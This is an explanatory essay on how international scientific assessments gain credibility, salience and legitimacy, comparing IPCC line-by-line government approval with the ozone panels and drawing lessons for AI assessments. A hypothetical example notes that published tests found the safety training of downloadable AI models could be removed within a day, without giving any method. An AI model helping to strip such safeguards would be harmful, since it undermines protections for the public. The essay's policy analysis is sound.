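# Credibility, Salience and Legitimacy in International Scientific Assessments of AI

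## What makes a scientific assessment credible, salient and legitimate

A scientific assessment is an organised review of existing research, written by experts to inform decisions. The experts gather the published evidence on a question, judge how strong it is, and set out where researchers agree and disagree. Many assessments serve a single government, while international assessments serve many governments, often with different aims. Since the 1980s, international assessments have covered the ozone layer, climate change and biodiversity, and since a summit in Britain in 2023 they have also covered the capabilities and risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

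Some governments with good universities write their own scientific assessments, but other countries may distrust the results in a negotiation. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) describes a Harvard research project on the United Nations ozone talks, which concluded that participants presumed political interests had tainted any science a particular country produced. Negotiators also had to worry that their own citizens would see agreement on another country's science as a sellout. No single country owns a joint assessment, so governments have less room to dispute the facts, even if they still disagree about what to do. Evidence about AI invites the same suspicion because much of it comes from the firms that build the most advanced models, and those firms are in a few countries.

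### Three judgements by an audience

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) starts from a simple case in which one scientist informs one official. What interests the scientist may not be relevant to any decision the official has to make, so the first requirement is that the information be salient, or relevant. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official has to decide whom to believe, so credibility also matters. Adding a second official with other interests raises the question of legitimacy, which covers who chose the problem, whose concerns the experts considered, and whether this was fair.

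Salience is the degree to which an assessment answers its audience's questions in time for them to use the answers. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall, and even an accurate forecast is too late to help if it arrives after planting. Information can also lack salience because its scope is too broad or too narrow for the person making the decision.

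Credibility is the degree to which an audience judges the evidence and arguments scientifically sound. Few officials can check a climate model or a test of an AI system for themselves, so they judge indirectly, by looking at who took part, which organisations backed the work and whether vested interests seemed to drive the result. Over time, they can also consider whether the scientists' earlier conclusions proved correct.

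Legitimacy is the degree to which an audience judges the assessment process to be fair, unbiased and respectful of its interests and values. Because legitimacy depends on the process, a report can be entirely accurate and still lack it.

Credibility, salience and legitimacy are judgements, and people can judge the same assessment differently. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with planning for a depleted aquifer. State officials trust the state geological survey, which employs the best geologists in the state and submits its work to peer review. Local landowners think the survey's geologists do not understand conditions on their land. Similarly, one government may find an assessment of AI credible while another distrusts the same assessment. People also more readily find a source credible or fair when others already do.

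The central claim of Cash and colleagues is that an assessment needs a minimum level of credibility, salience and legitimacy with several audiences at the same time, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. Their example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the UN Environment Programme presented in November 1995. *From science to policy* (Cash and Clark, 2001) reports that it ran to over 1,000 pages and drew on over 1,500 scientists. The parties to the biodiversity convention, its intended audience, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. Their example of missing legitimacy is the early climate assessments, in which participants from developing countries objected that the process had few scientists or perspectives from their part of the world.

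The evidence for this in the 2002 paper comes from a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding and fisheries. A journal article from the same project, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes that efforts to use science are more likely to work when they raise the three qualities together. Nobody in the project located the thresholds, and Cash and colleagues admit that they found no formula for balancing the qualities. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) call the concepts hazy in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*. Dunn and Laing (2017) argue in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* that the concepts are closer to scientists' concerns than to policymakers'. The three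 terms are still the common vocabulary for comparing assessment bodies.

### Working on the boundary

Scientists try to keep politics out of their work to protect the authority of their findings, and politicians keep decisions in their own hands to protect their claim to represent the public. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for efforts to separate science from other activities, for instance by ascribing certain methods or values to it. *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001) summarizes the conclusion of later scholars that no fixed set of traits distinguishes science from everything else, and that where the line falls depends on circumstances and strategy. For example, a panel can present the statement that a risk is "acceptable" as a technical finding or leave it to ministers, and either choice moves the boundary.

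Studies of scientists who advise regulators found that blurring the line between science and politics can make policymaking more productive than strictly separating them. But with too much blurring, politics may be mistaken for science, or science for politics. One proposed remedy is the boundary organization, a body that works between scientists and policymakers. Guston and colleagues give three criteria for such a body. It provides objects, such as models or reports, that both sides can use for their own purposes; a researcher might read a report as a survey of the field, while a diplomat cites it in a negotiation. It involves people from both sides, usually with professional go-betweens. And it is separately accountable to each side.

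An assessment organisation stays credible and salient mainly because it answers to both scientists and governments. Answering to scientists gives it a reason to resist politically convenient edits, and answering to governments gives it a reason to care whether anyone uses its reports. An organisation that satisfies both can still be closed. The US Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, chiefly to show fiscal discipline, although the office had earned a reputation for neutrality.

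Day to day, these bodies communicate, translate and mediate. Communicating means talking throughout the project rather than just delivering a finished report, as *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* also argues. Translating means explaining jargon and probabilities, and probabilities are harder. Forecasters in southern Africa, for example, struggled to put a probabilistic drought forecast in terms a farmer could act on. Mediating means settling who decides what when the two sides want different things.

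Cash and colleagues found all three qualities in a project in southwest Nebraska, where a water district needed a model of its aquifer. Farmers and state managers chose the questions, such as how a cap on pumping or a switch from corn to wheat would affect the aquifer. Federal and university scientists built the model and kept control of peer review. The district's manager and a county agricultural agent mediated between the two groups. The manager answered to a locally elected board and had to follow state regulations, while the agent answered to a county board and a university department. Several districts in Texas had no such mediators. By the late 1990s their managers wanted to limit pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade their constituents. Cash and colleagues describe the Nebraska boundary between users and scientists as selectively porous, because it let in users' questions but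 not interference with the results. Such a boundary is harder to apply when the users are governments that dispute the results themselves.

### How raising one quality can lower another

Suppose a panel of scientists has written a sound draft that several governments distrust, and it invites those governments to review the draft. Their officials can put objections on the record and see how the panel responds, which raises the assessment's legitimacy. But a researcher who reads the final text cannot easily tell which changes were based on evidence and which were made to satisfy officials. The appearance of political influence may lower the assessment's credibility even if no official altered its numbers.

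In response, the panel excludes the officials. Researchers trust the next draft more, but it is less salient because nobody on the panel now knows which decisions are pending. It also loses legitimacy, because governments that had no part in choosing the experts see the panel as closed to them. Cash and colleagues note the same drawback when a panel excludes sceptics or unconventional experts to protect its scientific standing.

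An assessment panel can choose to write for a single user. The text will then fit that user's decision closely, but it will not answer other readers' questions, and they may suspect that the user shaped its conclusions. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) cites a decision tool for water management whose close ties to policy made it highly relevant but left some stakeholders unhappy with its credibility and legitimacy. It also cites the climate panel's emissions scenarios, which explored a wide range of conflicting views. This inclusiveness helped their legitimacy, but it led to so many complex storylines that the scenarios lost some of their relevance and credibility.

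### Four trade-offs in practice

Sarkki and colleagues studied how these conflicts arise in practice through two workshops of eleven people each and eight interviews, all in 2011, with scientists and policymakers who had worked on biodiversity assessments. The evidence comes from a small sample in one field and relies on what participants recalled, but it does show where people inside such bodies experience these conflicts.

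Universities reward published research, and assessments take scientists' time away from it. One interviewee recalled that volunteers on Britain's two-year national ecosystem assessment were exhausted after thirteen months, and called the end of it "survival of the fittest". Officials face a similar problem, because long discussions of science can look like a distraction from their proper work. They also change posts so often that the assessment body loses institutional memory. An assessment loses credibility if respected scientists stay away, and salience if officials do. If only people with time to spare take part, the range of views narrows. Formal credit for assessment work in hiring and promotion would ease these problems.

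Assessments face a trade-off between clarity and complexity. A short, firm message is easier to use, but a full account of the uncertainties is more honest and treats rival views more fairly. A scientist who worked on the third *Global Biodiversity Outlook*, a UN report, said its summary left out the uncertainties in its extinction scenarios, even though the scientists considered those uncertainties among their key findings. Policymakers had wanted clear tipping points. But one policymaker said it was "completely wrong" to think officials cannot handle ambiguity. Officials presented with an absolute truth can only accept or reject it, and they often reject it. Sarkki and colleagues suggest that officials want to hear more about uncertainty while they are still defining the problem, and less once they have to carry out a policy.

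The trade-off between speed and quality is the most familiar of the four. "We cannot wait for three years," one policymaker said of peer-reviewed studies. Peer review takes time, and so does consulting everyone with a stake, so haste threatens legitimacy as well as credibility. The climate panel's 2007 report included an unfounded projection that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and opponents used it to attack the whole review process. Sarkki and colleagues think authors can ease even this trade-off by learning the policy calendar early and sharing interim results. But interim results carry a risk, because a minister who has taken a public position on weak early evidence may not want to abandon it.

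The last trade-off is between providing what scientists think is important and what governments ask for. Work without a mandate is easy to dismiss. An interviewee said of delegates who received the same *Outlook* that "they did not ask for it". Work that only follows requests may miss a danger that no ministry has noticed yet, and rivals may see it as serving whoever requested it. Sarkki and colleagues therefore separate relevance from demand, since knowledge can be relevant to a decision before anyone asks for it, and supplying it may create the demand.

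Answering a government's question also differs from telling the government what to do. A policy-relevant statement describes a problem, or what would probably follow from each of several options, while a policy-prescriptive statement recommends one option. "Testing AI models before release would catch more failures and delay release by two months" would be policy-relevant. "Governments should require testing before release" is prescriptive, because it depends on how much delay a given gain in safety is worth, which evidence cannot settle. Prescription is risky for a body that serves governments with opposed aims, since any government that dislikes the advice gains a reason to question the science behind it. Sarkki and colleagues borrow political scientist Roger Pielke's contrast between the issue advocate, whose clear message may have more effect in some cases, and the honest broker, who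 lays out the options and probably earns more credibility. The line between the two is not perfectly clear, because choosing which options to compare already influences the decision.

### When the qualities reinforce each other

Credibility, salience and legitimacy can also rise together, and Cash and colleagues list nearly as many ways for this to happen as ways for a gain in one to weaken another. For example, when scientists from developing countries join an assessment that northern institutions dominate, they may make it more credible by bringing evidence that was missing and more salient by asking questions that matter at home. Their participation also makes the assessment more legitimate by giving their governments a share in the result.

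Before the cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed, the official assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were seeing. The inshore fishermen called the process unfair. Their information also contradicted the offshore picture of a healthy stock, so a fairer process would have been scientifically better too. Canada's fisheries department later opened its assessments to more of the people affected, and preliminary interviews suggested that both legitimacy and credibility had improved.

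Successful cases are similar in that the newcomers added something to the evidence. A forecasting centre for the US-affiliated Pacific islands used data from local water managers, who believed its forecasts partly because they described streams and rainfall the managers knew. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes regional hubs for satellite data that combined respected local hosts, leading scientists and services that users helped to design. This built enough trust for agencies that had guarded their data to start sharing it. Conflict between credibility, salience and legitimacy seems more likely where newcomers can only object to the wording.

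### One finding under three procedures

A hypothetical example shows how much procedure matters. A panel has drafted a sentence about AI models whose files anyone can download and alter: "In nine of eleven published tests, a person with ordinary programming skill removed a model's safety training within a day; few of the tests covered models from the past year." Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers in the field know the eleven tests. Country A is home to companies that release such models. Country B has few AI researchers, and its health ministry must decide within two months whether hospitals may use these models.

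Under the first procedure, delegates from all member governments agree on the wording with the authors. Country A objects that the sentence singles out its companies, and Country B asks for a mention of hospitals. After eight months the text reads: "Published tests indicate that users can, under some conditions, remove the safety training of some models, with possible effects in sectors including health." Under the second, the scientists work without delegates, other scientists review the draft, and the sentence is unchanged after five months. Under the third, the panel writes for Country B's ministry and delivers in six weeks: "Hospitals should assume that an intruder with access to a model's files can disable its safeguards within a day." This version omits the caveat about newer models and adds a recommendation.

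| Audience | Governments agree the wording | Scientists work alone | The panel writes for one ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Lose the count of tests and suspect a bargain | Gain a sentence they can check against the studies | Lose the caveat and doubt that six weeks allowed proper review |
| Country A | Gains a text it helped to write and cannot easily disown | Loses its say and asks why none of its engineers took part | Loses its say, and sees that another government chose the question |
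| Country B | Gains a voice, six months after its decision | Gains sound evidence, three months late and silent on hospitals | Gains a usable answer in time |

Small changes would alter these reactions. If Country A's engineers had used the review to share tests of their newest models, the authors could have had a good reason to drop the caveat, and researchers might have trusted the agreed text more than the original. Readers also can't pick the best version by adding up the columns, because the choice depends on which audience has to act. If only Country A can change how companies release the models, even a sound sentence may achieve very little if Country A rejects it.

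Institutions have made this choice in different ways. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN-linked body founded in 1988, assesses climate research and asks its member governments to approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The ozone panels are small groups of experts who assess science, effects and technology for the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. The International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) is a series written by experts, which governments mandated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and its scientific chair controls the text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts, appointed by the UN General Assembly in February 2026, and publishes its findings without government approval. AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test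 advanced AI models and so produce some of the evidence that the AI Safety Report and the UN Panel assess.

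## The case for government approval: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Governments have more control over the conclusions of the IPCC than over those of almost any other scientific body, and this was largely an American idea. In 1986 a small advisory group of scientists began briefing international organisations on greenhouse gases. Some US officials, particularly in the Department of Energy, did not want a group of scientists to become the authority on a matter so important to the fossil fuel industry. The United States insisted on an intergovernmental body, and in 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC. Its members are countries, and its scientists work in three groups, which assess the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how people can adapt to them, and ways to cut emissions (mitigation).

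Many scientists now defend the IPCC's requirement for government approval, which began partly as a way to restrain scientists. They argue that governments take the science more seriously because they had to agree to it.

### Why approval might bind a government

Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the scientists who wrote it in the room. Defenders say that approval gives governments ownership of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, explain that participants generally expect nobody to question an approved statement in other negotiations, above all those under the UN climate convention.

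Government approval makes an inconvenient finding harder for a minister to dismiss. If foreign scientists wrote it on their own, the minister can say that they misunderstood the country or had an agenda. That is harder to say about a sentence that the minister's own delegation could have blocked but let through. Approval also gives other readers evidence that a sentence has been scrutinized. An oil exporter and a low-lying island state have opposed interests in climate policy, so a statement that both accepted has survived readers with good reasons to look for flaws. Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter, took part in the March 2023 session, at which governments approved a summary that opens by stating that human activities "have unequivocally caused global warming", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

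Delegates also learn the science by negotiating the text. They need some idea of what a sentence on cumulative emissions means before they can negotiate it, and the scientists who wrote it are there to explain. Jean Ripert, who chaired the talks that produced the 1992 climate convention, credited the IPCC with making agreement possible by educating officials. But what delegates learn may not reach the rest of their government. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) found that British legislators underestimated this urgency, although their government had approved the IPCC summaries that describe it.

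Ownership also has limits, because a determined government can still disown findings it has approved. In 2018, after governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States put on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report, though other governments still used its evidence in the negotiations. Approval does make findings harder to disown. Campaigners now cite approved summaries in climate lawsuits, as De Pryck and Hulme note, and a government presumably finds it awkward to contest in court what it agreed to in plenary.

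### Who has the last word at each step

The IPCC (2013) sets out its procedure in an appendix to its governing principles. A report starts with a scoping meeting, where participants draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and members of the Bureau (the elected officers who lead the IPCC's scientific work) nominate participants, and the Bureau of the relevant working group chooses among them. The Panel, all the member governments meeting together, then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its outline, schedule and budget.

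Governments make the final decision on what the IPCC will assess. De Pryck and Hulme report that some delegations have opposed including terms such as "fossil fuel" in outlines, or references to countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement. Authors still have a lot of freedom within each chapter, but governments can keep a topic out at this stage more easily than they can remove a finding years later.

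Governments have less control over who writes the report. They and the observer organisations nominate candidates, and the working group's Bureau selects the authors. For the sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, the IPCC chose 721 experts from 2,858 nominations (Crippa and Bayer, 2026, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*). The rules call for a range of views, regions and experience, but rich countries still supply a disproportionate share of authors.

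The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research, and they must describe rival views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it and who check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The authors make the final decisions in both rounds. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the report is final, so governments can see how the authors answered their comments.

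Governments then approve the summary line by line in a session that usually lasts about a week. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting the summary, and governments send written comments before the session. The authors sit on a podium, assess each request for a change and propose new wording. If delegates can't agree, the chair may send them to an informal huddle in the corridor or to a contact group, which has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Discussion of a sentence ends when nobody asks to speak.

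Neither governments nor authors can settle a sentence in the summary alone. Every statement has to be consistent with the full report, which gives the authors grounds to refuse wording that the evidence does not support. De Pryck and Hulme say that changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But this protection mostly covers what goes into the summary, and governments can still leave out a true statement if they fail to agree on it. The rules also allow the summary to record a disagreement, for example in a footnote, but governments are reluctant to be named in this way.

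The authors have some informal power to resist deletions. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative and agreed on a text the next day.

Finally, governments accept the full report, which can exceed 1,000 pages. By accepting it they declare it comprehensive, objective and balanced, but they do not go through it line by line, and the cover must state that they have not approved it in detail. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, so scientists have the final say on nearly everything in them. The exception is that authors may have to change a chapter after acceptance to match the approved summary, and they must list such changes in writing. In principle the summary follows from the chapters, but this rule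 allows the summary some influence over them.

Governments review the synthesis report, which combines the work of all three groups, more closely. They approve its summary line by line and adopt the longer text section by section, roughly a page at a time.

### What governments change

Participants have described the approval sessions very differently. John Houghton, a former member of the Bureau, wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. After the session on mitigation in 2014, frustrated authors suggested they had ended up with a summary *by* policymakers.

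Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the final texts of eight summaries, from the fourth assessment in 2007 and the fifth in 2013 and 2014. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. A standard readability score based on word and sentence length rose for half and fell for the rest. The summaries were about as readable as comparable professionally edited texts, though they mostly contained more jargon.

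For the 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation, the team also classified all 886 revisions by purpose. The authors had made 598 of these before the session, mainly to improve clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The other 288 came from the session. Policy relevance accounted for 15% of the purposes of the session revisions, compared with 6% for the earlier ones, and delegates also asked for more examples. Most of the changes look like fairly ordinary editing, and the face-to-face negotiation seems to have made the summary more useful to governments.

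This evidence comes from insiders. Christopher Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the working group that wrote the 2014 summary, and the team relied on its own knowledge of the negotiations to decide why each change had happened. They knew things outsiders could not easily learn, but they also had some stake in the findings. The detailed classification also covers only one summary, whose approval went comparatively well.

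In a 2021 study, Kari De Pryck used ethnographic methods to follow how governments negotiated the summary of the 2014 synthesis report. She found a lot of arguing and compromise, and some bargaining. The distinction between arguing and bargaining matters for the claim that governments learn, because arguing requires delegates to offer reasons that the authors can test against the evidence, whereas bargaining lets them trade one sentence for another without anyone understanding either of them better. De Pryck and Hulme add that a small group of countries generally dominates the discussion. Governments that hardly speak may feel less ownership of the result, even though their silence counts as consent.

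Crippa and Bayer studied the written stage, in which governments sent 4,954 comments on the draft summary of the 2022 mitigation report. Research assistants compared successive versions of the text to see what had changed. After removing editorial comments and those that addressed several points or passages, Crippa and Bayer matched 3,646 comments with the authors responsible for each passage. The authors took up 31% of comments on average. A comment was more likely to succeed if authors from the same country handled it. American and German comments succeeded 37% of the time and Australian ones 43%, though St Lucia and Belgium also had high success rates with few or no authors of their own.

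The reason for this is less clear. Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments lean on authors directly, because authors who worked for a government did not seem to favour its comments. They think academics have career reasons to please their home governments, such as appointments and research funding. However, when they surveyed 225 IPCC authors and randomly varied which government a comment came from, they found no favouritism. They attribute this to respondents having to decide individually, without a team or a full report to point to. The main finding is also a correlation, which could arise because scientists and officials from the same country notice the same gaps in a draft.

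If the bias is real, abolishing the approval session would not remove it, because it arises during written review, when the authors control the text. Many assessments that publish without government approval still invite governments to comment on drafts, so they could have the same bias with less public scrutiny.

### Deleted figures and contested sentences

The best-known dispute over approval took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary on mitigation. The draft included figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or by income. Governments could not agree on them, and three figures and ten figure panels were removed. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, by Mach and colleagues' count. Delegates also clashed over a paragraph on how effective the Kyoto Protocol had been.

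Negotiations for the Paris Agreement were under way, and one of the hardest questions was how to divide the effort between richer and poorer countries. A negotiator could use a chart of emissions by income group to argue that middle-income countries should do more, even though the chart included no recommendation about who should cut emissions. The authors considered it a standard way to present data, but some governments thought it would weaken their position in the talks.

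Scientists who had worked on the report disagreed in *Science* that year about what to do. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi wanted to give more prominence to the chapters and the Technical Summary, which governments do not edit line by line. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha thought scientists should keep writing summaries with governments and anticipate how different countries would read a chart. Victor later proposed taking the most controversial political questions out of the IPCC.

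The changes made in Berlin removed content from the summary more than they reduced its accuracy. The deleted material did not turn out to be wrong, and the analysis behind it stayed in the full report. Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up to the controversy, makes a similar distinction, judging that the IPCC's full volumes, at about 2,000 pages each, largely succeed in presenting the best research objectively. Neither Mach and colleagues nor De Pryck and Hulme describe a case in which governments forced a false statement into a summary. The usual complaints are about vague wording, added caveats and omissions.

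A summary can still mislead by omission, for example if it describes total emissions accurately but says little about where they come from. Mach and colleagues accept that heavy deletion can distort a summary by limiting its scope and balance. A busy official is unlikely to look for the missing chart in a 2,000-page volume. The deletions in Berlin made the summary less salient for anyone working on how to share the effort, and less credible to some researchers. In exchange, the IPCC kept the consent of governments that would otherwise have rejected the text.

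Politically sensitive text can survive government approval and even get longer. In September 2013 governments considered the finding that warming depends almost linearly on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, which implies a fixed budget for future emissions. *Changing climate change*, a study of how this idea passed through the IPCC, reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. The IPCC authors had expected opposition and had prepared support for each sentence in the underlying chapter. The passage was reportedly the last that governments approved, and it grew from 145 words to 275.

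The drafts of two summaries from 2014 each had a box on the convention's goal of avoiding dangerous climate change. One box grew by a third during long discussion and was approved, while the other was removed. Mach and colleagues think the mood of a session and the skill of its chair help explain such differences. This is plausible but hard to test with so few cases.

The 2023 synthesis report shows both outcomes. Governments accepted that human activities had caused global warming. But EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that when Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out. Governments approving an AI assessment would probably behave similarly. For example, they might agree that safety training often fails but delete a table showing which countries' models fail most.

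### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's most damaging mistake, the unfounded claim about Himalayan glaciers, appeared in a regional chapter of the 2007 report on impacts. Governments had accepted that chapter without discussing it in detail. The claim was not in the Summary for Policymakers, so line-by-line approval played no part in the error. The chapter relied on a report by WWF, an environmental group, rather than on peer-reviewed research. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it was not corrected.

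The error became a public scandal in early 2010, a few months after hackers had released emails between prominent climate scientists that critics said showed an effort to shut out dissenting views. The IPCC first defended the glacier claim and then admitted the mistake. It invited the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review its procedures. The council published its report on 31 August 2010, and the IPCC made several changes in response, as Hicks and Ward recount.

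The council found that the assessment process had been successful overall. Its recommendations included a stronger role for review editors, clearer rules on sources outside the peer-reviewed literature and a more consistent way to describe uncertainty. The IPCC has since set up a procedure for investigating and correcting possible errors, and an executive committee that can act between sessions. It revised much of the rest of its procedures at a session in Kampala in November 2011, including those for expert review and the approval of summaries (IPCC, 2011).

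The council recommended that governments send written comments on a summary before the approval session, and the procedure now requires this. In the 2014 summary that Mach and colleagues classified, about two thirds of the changes came from the written-comment stage. Authors have weeks to check a change proposed in writing against the literature, whereas in the session they may have to answer within hours. Written comments also leave a record of who asked for what.

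The council also noticed that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy, at a time when critics were questioning Pachauri's outside advisory work. Governments adopted one in 2011. It requires officers, authors and review editors to declare interests that could impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest, and the IPCC tries to balance opinions by choosing authors with different views. People who work in industry can still take part, and employees of Saudi Aramco, Chevron and Toyota helped write the 2022 mitigation report. An AI assessment would face the same issue, since many of the leading experts work for AI companies or own shares in them.

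These reforms addressed the causes of the glacier error quite well, but it is harder to say how far they restored trust. Bremer and Wagner (2025), in *A Model at its Limits*, interviewed nine IPCC authors, who thought that outright denial had become marginal by the fifth assessment in 2014 because the evidence had grown stronger. The sample is small and mostly based in Europe, and IPCC authors are not the best judges of their own credibility. Still, the IPCC's later troubles have mostly involved time and money rather than factual errors.

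### The seventh assessment and the limits of consensus

Governments have been unable to agree when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. In Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed for the sixth consecutive time, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes. Many countries want all three reports to be ready for the second global stocktake, a formal review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a UN summit in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after the stocktake.

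Countries that favour a slower schedule say that haste would make the process less inclusive, especially for developing countries. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) points out that the IPCC only selected authors in August 2025, which would leave them less than three years. Countries that want a faster schedule reply that the IPCC can include more people through dedicated support rather than delay (Climate Analytics, 2025). An envoy from a Pacific island state called the continued delay by "a handful of countries" a travesty.

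Both sides have a point, so it is difficult to tell a sincere concern about inclusion from a wish to keep new evidence out of the stocktake. The delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four timetables. Two would have delivered everything by October 2028, and the other two would have pushed one or two reports into 2029. Under all four, the report on impacts would appear after the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even on the fastest schedule, the reports would therefore be more useful for the stocktake's political conclusion than for its technical work.

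Money has become part of the dispute. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reports that the US withdrawal has put the IPCC's budget under significant pressure. In 2025 governments could agree on a budget only for the following year. The Addis Ababa meeting ended with no budget for the rest of the cycle, so governments reconvened online in December 2026. There they agreed on funding for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session calls the 2027 budget partial. The IPCC said that all its planned work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called that announcement optimistic and even "misleading", because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

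Consensus on the science itself has held up better. In an interview carried by SpaceDaily in December 2025, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said that only one summary in its history had failed to win approval, and that the sessions had not become much more difficult over time. Skea has an interest in saying so, and governments have not yet considered the main summaries of the seventh assessment for approval. But IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline* reports that governments agreed on the outlines of all three reports in February 2025, at the same session where they failed to agree on the dates.

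Governments probably find it easier to agree on text than on a timetable, because authors can point to the underlying report when a government objects to a sentence, while no evidence can settle whether a report should appear in September 2028 or July 2029. If governments can't agree on a sentence, the rest of the summary can go ahead without it, but failure to agree on a timetable is likely to delay the reports, which is what some of the governments wanted in the first place. Consensus rules favour whoever is content with the outcome when talks fail, which in the IPCC has been omission or delay.

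The US withdrawal raises another problem, because approval only creates ownership among governments that take part. Nearly 50 American scientists were still working as authors in December 2025, with support from US philanthropies, so the IPCC still has American expertise. But a future US administration will not have agreed to the text that other governments approve without it. The US absence may make some approval sessions easier, because the US can't block sentences, while weakening the main argument for holding them.

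Consensus approval can work even when large states contest the subject, as long as they want a report and are willing to argue about evidence. It works badly when a state would prefer a late report or none. A new body could have governments approve summaries by consensus, as the IPCC does, without requiring consensus on schedules and budgets. If its founding rules fixed publication dates and several years of funding, a government that disliked a draft would have to argue about the wording before the deadline. Governments would still have to agree to those rules before they knew which findings they would dislike.

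## The case for small technical panels that serve a treaty: the ozone assessments

The parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year to make decisions, such as which chemicals to restrict and how much to pay poorer countries to switch to others. The ozone panels' job is to inform those decisions. Governments choose many of the questions and have a large say in who answers them, but their delegates do not edit the answers.

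The case for this arrangement depends on where governments bargain. At an IPCC approval session, the summary is the only text being negotiated, so a government worried about its position in other talks defends that position sentence by sentence. Ozone delegates also negotiate a treaty, so if they dislike what a finding implies, they can oppose the treaty measure and leave the finding alone. They also cannot easily call the assessments irrelevant, because they wrote the questions the panels answer. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, makes the fullest version of this case in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), where he credits much of the treaty's success to the form of its assessments.

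### From rival national reports to a joint assessment

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, rise to the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European governments did much less, and American, British and other bodies continued to publish their own assessments. The estimates also kept changing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost, and in 1984 it estimated 2–4%. With such different estimates available, almost any delegate could cite a respectable report to support their position.

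Studies of how far industry could cut its use of CFCs did not help supporters of a treaty either. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* describes two, one by the academy and one by Rand, an American research institute. Both drew on industry surveys and interviews. Rand concluded that the United States could cut its use by at most 25% at any price, and the academy put the limit at 50%. People who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the companies, so they could not show that such cuts were feasible.

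About 150 scientists from 11 countries then wrote a joint assessment, published in 1986 and coordinated by NASA with the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and others. They reported that atmospheric levels of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in a decade. According to Parson, the assessment's authority mattered more than its novelty, since no government had a national report of similar standing to set against it. In 1985 governments had signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate but did not require cuts. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, under which developed countries would halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole by then but did not yet agree on its cause.

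NASA also convened the Ozone Trends Panel, in which more than 100 scientists rechecked the satellite and ground measurements. On 15 March 1988 they announced that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole and that ozone had also declined over the northern mid-latitudes. Early that month DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March it said it would phase out CFCs.

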